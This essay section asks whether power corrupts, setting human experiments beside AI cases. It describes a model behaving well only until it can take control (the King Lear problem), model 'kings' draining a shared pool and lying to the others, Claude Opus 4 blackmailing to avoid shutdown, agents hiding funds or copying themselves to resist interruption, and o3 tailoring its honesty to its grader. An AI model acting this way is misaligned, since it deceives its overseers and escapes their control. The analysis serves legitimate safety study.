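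The premise that feedback is deferential is mostly false for AI training today. Developers can retrain or retire a model, so the model is the subordinate and the raters don't need its favour. That would change if the raters came to depend on the model they were rating.

In an earlier example, 40 per cent of raters spotted the error in a pleasing wrong answer, and training cut that answer's share from 10 to about 4 per cent. If the AI system also decided which raters got more work, some who spotted the error might keep quiet and score the answer as the others do. If a quarter of them did so, training would raise the answer's share to about 15 per cent, and if half did, to 45 per cent. These raters would be flattering the system in the full sense of the word, and the system could learn from them without being vain. But a developer can prevent this by giving a system no influence over the people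 who rate it.

The last premise, that AI systems learn from feedback, is true in training but only partly true after release.

### Changed, revealed or selected

The analogy also assumes that powerful people behave badly because something changed them. Power may instead have revealed what they were already willing to do, or people who were already bad may have been more likely to seek power.

If power changes a person, it changes her policy, π(a | s). If power reveals her, π stays the same and the situation, s, changes, because she can now do things that other people used to prevent. If bad people seek power, neither π nor s has to change, and the powerful are a different group of people from everyone else. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving people power at random and later taking it away.

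| Explanation | Power handed out at random | Power taken away again |
|---|---|---|
| Power changed the person | Conduct worsens, perhaps slowly | Some of the damage remains |
| Power revealed the person | Conduct worsens at once | Conduct improves at once |
| Bad people sought power | No change on average | No change on average |

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, leans towards the last explanation in *Does power corrupt?* Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She thinks he was the same reckless gambler before he made his billions and after he lost them. The explanation matters because a well-meaning person should avoid power if it corrupts people, but should compete for it if corrupt people tend to gain it.

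One reader replied to Cotra that people can't be sure which group they belong to. Suppose 10 per cent of those who want power for good ends would misuse it, and these people are four times as likely as the others to get it. They would then make up 31 per cent of those who succeed. So someone who gains power has reason to trust herself less than before, even if gaining it has not changed her.

Cotra doesn't rule out corruption altogether. She concedes that people who want favours will try to stay on good terms with a powerful person, and that this can distort what that person believes. This is the information channel, and it can mislead good and bad leaders alike.

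Selection matters even if an AI system doesn't seek power, because developers choose which models to release and customers choose which to put in charge. The essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* borrows another of Cotra's analogies, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, relying only on interviews and trial tasks that the child devises. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want to steal the company. Flatterers and thieves both have good reason to do well in the interview. If they do better than honest applicants, the child will tend to hire someone who was already untrustworthy before getting the job.

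### Power without flatterers

Researchers can at least rule out selection by assigning power at random. David Kipnis did this in a 1972 experiment, which MacLellan describes and tries to repeat in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013). Twenty-eight business students supervised workers. Half had powers such as raising pay, cutting it or transferring a worker, and the other half could only persuade. The workers were imaginary, so they could not flatter the students.

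The managers with powers relied on persuasion alone in 16 per cent of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. The other managers could use only persuasion, so this difference is not very surprising. But the managers with powers also rated their workers lower than the other managers did, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the lower the rating. About 35 per cent of them wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79 per cent of the managers without powers. The managers without powers were also almost three times as likely to say that the workers' effort came from the workers' own motivation.

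Kipnis found no difference in self-esteem between the two groups, so self-esteem doesn't explain these results. A simpler explanation is that a manager who can cut someone's pay never learns whether that person would have worked hard anyway. She may come to think less of her staff by fairly ordinary reasoning, even if nobody flatters her.

MacLellan found no published replication of Kipnis's result and ran a pilot with seven students. The pilot found no clear difference between managers with and without powers, and MacLellan suggests that blatant uses of power have become less acceptable since 1972. But seven people are far too few to show this. MacLellan also seems to have counted only threats of punishment as uses of power, although every manager who could offer a raise did so. Kipnis's result has therefore not been properly confirmed or refuted.

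Other experiments suggest that power makes people worse at using advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), by See, Morrison and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 254 adults guessed how much money was in three jars of coins. Some then wrote for two minutes about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. Everyone saw another person's estimates and could revise their own. The other person's estimates were correct to the nearest dollar, so people who ignored them were less accurate than they could have been.

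| What people wrote about | Confidence in first guesses (1 to 7) | Weight given to advice |
|---|---|---|
| Having power | 4.32 | 0.19 |
| Recent meals | 3.96 | 0.26 |
| Lacking power | 3.90 | 0.28 |

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Someone who first guessed $40 and then saw an estimate of $60 would move to about $44 with a weight of 0.19, and to about $46 with 0.28. People who wrote about having power made no better first guesses than people who wrote about lacking it.

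In another experiment with 126 students, the advice came from real earlier participants, who were sometimes wrong. Students who had written about having power gave the advice less weight, as before, and their final answers were less accurate.

See and colleagues argue that power works by raising people's confidence in their own judgement. If so, power can do harm through self-image even without Aide C. But in the coin experiment, taking confidence into account reduced the estimated effect of power only from 0.16 to 0.14, so most of the effect must have had another cause. People who remember having power may also remember how others deferred to them, so even this experiment doesn't completely exclude the influence of flattery.

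The writing exercise is open to doubt. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that a large project called Many Labs 3 found no evidence for the well-known related claim that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Galinsky, who helped to develop this kind of exercise, reports four experiments in which its effects shrank or reversed when people found it hard to recall an episode of power. That may explain some failures to replicate, but an effect that depends on how easily people recall a memory is weak evidence of what years in office do to them.

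Experiments that give people an actual role avoid this problem. The University of Colorado Boulder (2013) describes two experiments with about 300 students and reports that more power led to more dehumanisation, or seeing others as less than fully human. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned students to be managers, who decided whom to hire, or assistants, who reviewed the applications for them.

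Power affects people differently. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment in which feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. Moral identity here means how central being a moral person is to how someone sees themselves. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, note that power usually brings a sense of entitlement but that its effects are not always bad. These findings fit the idea that power reveals the character people already have, but none of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether years of power also change people.

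### The King Lear problem

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* argues that power could reveal what an AI system is already like in a similar way, and calls this the King Lear problem. In Shakespeare's play, Lear asks his daughters how much they love him before he divides his kingdom. Two of them flatter him, then show their contempt once he has given them his power.

Lear is the one who believes flattery, but the AI system is in his daughters' position. As long as developers can modify it or shut it down, it has a reason to behave well, whatever its goals are. Later, if many copies of it are working throughout the economy, it might have a real chance to take control. Developers can't safely test what it would do by giving it that chance.

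Karnofsky's other example is Volkswagen, which programmed some of its engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Engines have no mind, and their programming was the same on the road as in the laboratory. An AI system could also behave worse once it had power without having an ego, being flattered or learning anything new.

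Researchers can test a small version of the problem. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of a language model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round, every copy decided how much to take. The remaining money then doubled, up to a limit of $120, but if less than $12 remained, the pool was permanently lost.

In the first version of the game, all four copies had equal power. In the second, one copy was a boss, who chose after seeing what the others had taken but could take no more than they could. In the third, one was a king, who also chose last and could take everything that was left. In the fourth, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table gives the percentage of games in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

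| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who could lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure comes from only five games, and these models are no longer the strongest, but the pattern is clear. A developer who had watched only five games among equals would have thought GPT-5 a perfect steward of the pool and learned nothing about how it behaves as king. Nobody flattered the kings or retrained them, and their weights were the same in every version, so by the definition above, power revealed these models rather than changed them.

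The results don't show that the models wanted power. The instructions told each copy that it was a king or a peasant, and it may have imitated the kings or peasants in stories. But an AI system in a real company that took more than its share because it had read about kings would still leave less for its colleagues. People behave similarly. In the earlier experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker on which Borah based the game, giving one member of a group this kind of power was enough to undermine cooperation.

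An AI system that is immune to flattery could therefore still be unsafe to put in charge. Even if a developer could prove that praise had no effect on GPT-5 through any channel, the pool would have collapsed in all five games with a GPT-5 king.

### An adaptation that machines lack

People may misuse power for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, attributed this to evolution in 2008. Ancestors who used power to favour themselves and their children left more descendants, so people evolved to enjoy having power over others. They also evolved to have sincere good intentions before gaining power, because a would-be chief who openly planned to enrich himself would find few supporters. A young rebel can therefore sincerely intend to rule for everyone's good, and discover only after winning that he enjoys power and feels he deserves a little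 more than other people.

On this account, exercising power is itself rewarding. A ruler without yes-men could still learn to abuse his power, because the pleasure of getting his way would reinforce the abuse.

Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* argues that people should refuse to cheat their way to power even when it seems right, because their judgement is least trustworthy when it tells them to seize power for the common good. But he doesn't think a Friendly AI, meaning one designed to be good for people, would need this rule. He argues that the tendency to be corrupted by power is a specific biological adaptation and would not appear in such an AI by itself. *The Selfish Machine* attributes a similar argument to Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who hold that AI systems have no reason to develop a human-like drive for dominance because they did not evolve by natural selection.

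The argument is sound but limited. If evolution gave people a taste for power, there is one less reason to expect that taste in an AI system, which did not evolve. But Yudkowsky was describing a well-designed AI, and he has long warned that a badly designed one could be catastrophic. Training on human writing or on rewards could also give an AI system a similar taste.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that language models learn from the record of how people treat one another, including when one side has far more power or information. On their view, a model that threatens somebody is generalising from that record and needs no malice of its own. Anthropic has given a similar explanation for why Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test scenario to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training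 AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company now thinks this behaviour came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

The online essay *The selfish machine* describes an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection, because models differ from one another, later models inherit traits from earlier ones, and some are more successful than others. But this doesn't show that selection will favour a desire for power. Farmers bred dogs and cattle to be docile, and companies have good reasons to keep the models that do as they are told.

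Flattery can corrupt a learner through false information and reinforcement even if the learner has no evolved love of power. A false harvest report would mislead a ruler with perfectly good motives, and training on approval doesn't depend on the learner being ambitious.

### How reward could teach power-seeking

Alex Turner has argued that reward need not become what a system wants, but he thinks it could still teach a system to seek power. In an essay on his website, he points out that developers train AI agents to finish tasks reliably without help, and that many tasks go better with more money, computing power or access. An agent that gathers these things will often succeed, and training will reinforce whatever led it to gather them. That might be a habit of getting what the current task needs, or a broader tendency to get more for itself whenever it can.

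Turner compares this with the way training on approval can reinforce sycophancy. In both cases the system learns a shortcut because the shortcut works on many tasks. Here the AI system is the flatterer rather than the flattered king, and the argument does not depend on anyone flattering the system.

His first examples are minor. An agent reserves more computing power than it needs, just in case. Another agent, which earns money online for its user, moves a little of it into its own Bitcoin wallet. In a more serious case, an agent pays to run a copy of itself elsewhere and explains that it could serve the user better if it were harder to interrupt. It might even believe this, much as Yudkowsky's young rebel believes in his cause.

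Turner predicted, in terms he admits are vague, that developers would find it easier to steer agents towards power than towards other goals, and that agents would seek power in situations unlike their training, though not as part of a larger plan. *SysAdmin* (2026) partly tests these predictions. It put seven leading models in charge of a simulated computer system, gave them 2,800 tasks in all, and looked for signs that a model was gathering resources it didn't need, avoiding oversight or resisting shutdown. After correcting for scoring errors, it estimated that the models did so in 0 to about 5 per cent of tasks.

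This is mildly reassuring about these models. If training had given them a strong general tendency to seek power, they should have done so more often in a job with so many opportunities. It is weaker evidence against the small habits Turner describes, since 5 per cent would be one task in twenty, and an agent that works all day may do hundreds. The researchers detected power-seeking every time they explicitly told models to seek power. This shows that their method can catch open power-seeking, but not that power is easier to teach as a goal than any other.

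Turner's argument also explains why approval is an imprecise remedy. An agent that borrows computing power to finish a job and one that enjoys having it may do exactly the same thing on that job. Even an honest, careful rater who approves the result will reinforce whichever motive produced it.

### Mistakes and changed aims

"Worse conduct" can mean that a leader pursues the same aims less competently, or that her values have changed and she now pursues different aims. These problems call for different remedies, because a leader who has made a mistake will usually welcome the facts, while one whose aims have changed may use them to pursue her new aims more effectively.

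False information alone causes errors of competence without changing the learner's basic aims. The AI manager that treated a crashed trial as a success was still trying to make money for the company, and would have cancelled the project if it had seen the crash log. Such errors can do as much harm as malice, as the grain reports of 1958 helped to show.

Reinforcement can create a habit or strengthen a motive. An AI manager that learns to keep failing projects going because its raters approve has a bad habit, but it may have no new aim. The late version of o3 had apparently learned more than a habit of finishing tasks, because its honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

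An inflated self-image can also affect both judgement and values. A leader who overrates her judgement makes worse decisions in pursuit of the same aims. If she comes to feel exempt from the rules, she has changed her view of what she owes other people. The closest evidence of such a change in values in AI systems is that models misbehaved much less widely after training that described their cheating as permitted, but there are other explanations for that result.

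It can be hard to tell from conduct alone which kind of failure has occurred. In Borah's game, each copy earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left behind. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes all of it earns $25 and ends the game. A king who takes only $15 earns $20, and the pool grows back to $120. The king would earn $240 by doing the same in all twelve rounds.

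So a king who empties the pool in the first round is greedy but gets less than he could have. Borah separately asked six of the models to choose between taking as much as possible at once and a restrained strategy that yielded more in the end. They chose correctly between 92 and 96 per cent of the time, so most of the kings that ruined their pools could work out that restraint would get them more. Better information would probably not have saved the pool. More competent models might have saved it, but only until the last round, when a selfish king does best by taking everything.

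Power can also make the results of an AI system's conduct worse even if its skill and aims stay the same. Suppose the AI manager wrongly continues one in fifty failing projects, and each of these loses an average of $6 million a quarter. If it handles one failing project, it will usually do no harm, but if it handles fifty, it will lose an average of $6 million every quarter. Its owners might think that power had changed it, even though its error rate was the same.

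### Fixed weights and continued learning

An AI system with fixed weights can't drift the way a flattered king is said to, except through its notes and files. But power can still reveal dispositions that the system's earlier work never brought out. Any resulting failure would tend to come suddenly, when the system first gets the authority, and in every copy that gets it.

The analogy fits better if the system keeps learning while it holds power. People who depend on it would then supply the feedback, some of them would hide its mistakes from it, and each round of training would make those mistakes more likely. The change could be too gradual for anyone to notice, and it could affect the system's aims as well as its skill.

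Developers who saw a powerful system behaving badly could test whether power had revealed an existing fault or later training had introduced one. They could take the version saved before the system gained power, give it the same authority in a simulation, and compare the two. If the old version behaves just as badly, the fault was already there. If only the new version does, later training changed it. To see whether deference was to blame, they could train another copy of the old version on the same work and with the same amount of feedback, but use raters who have nothing to gain from the system's favour.
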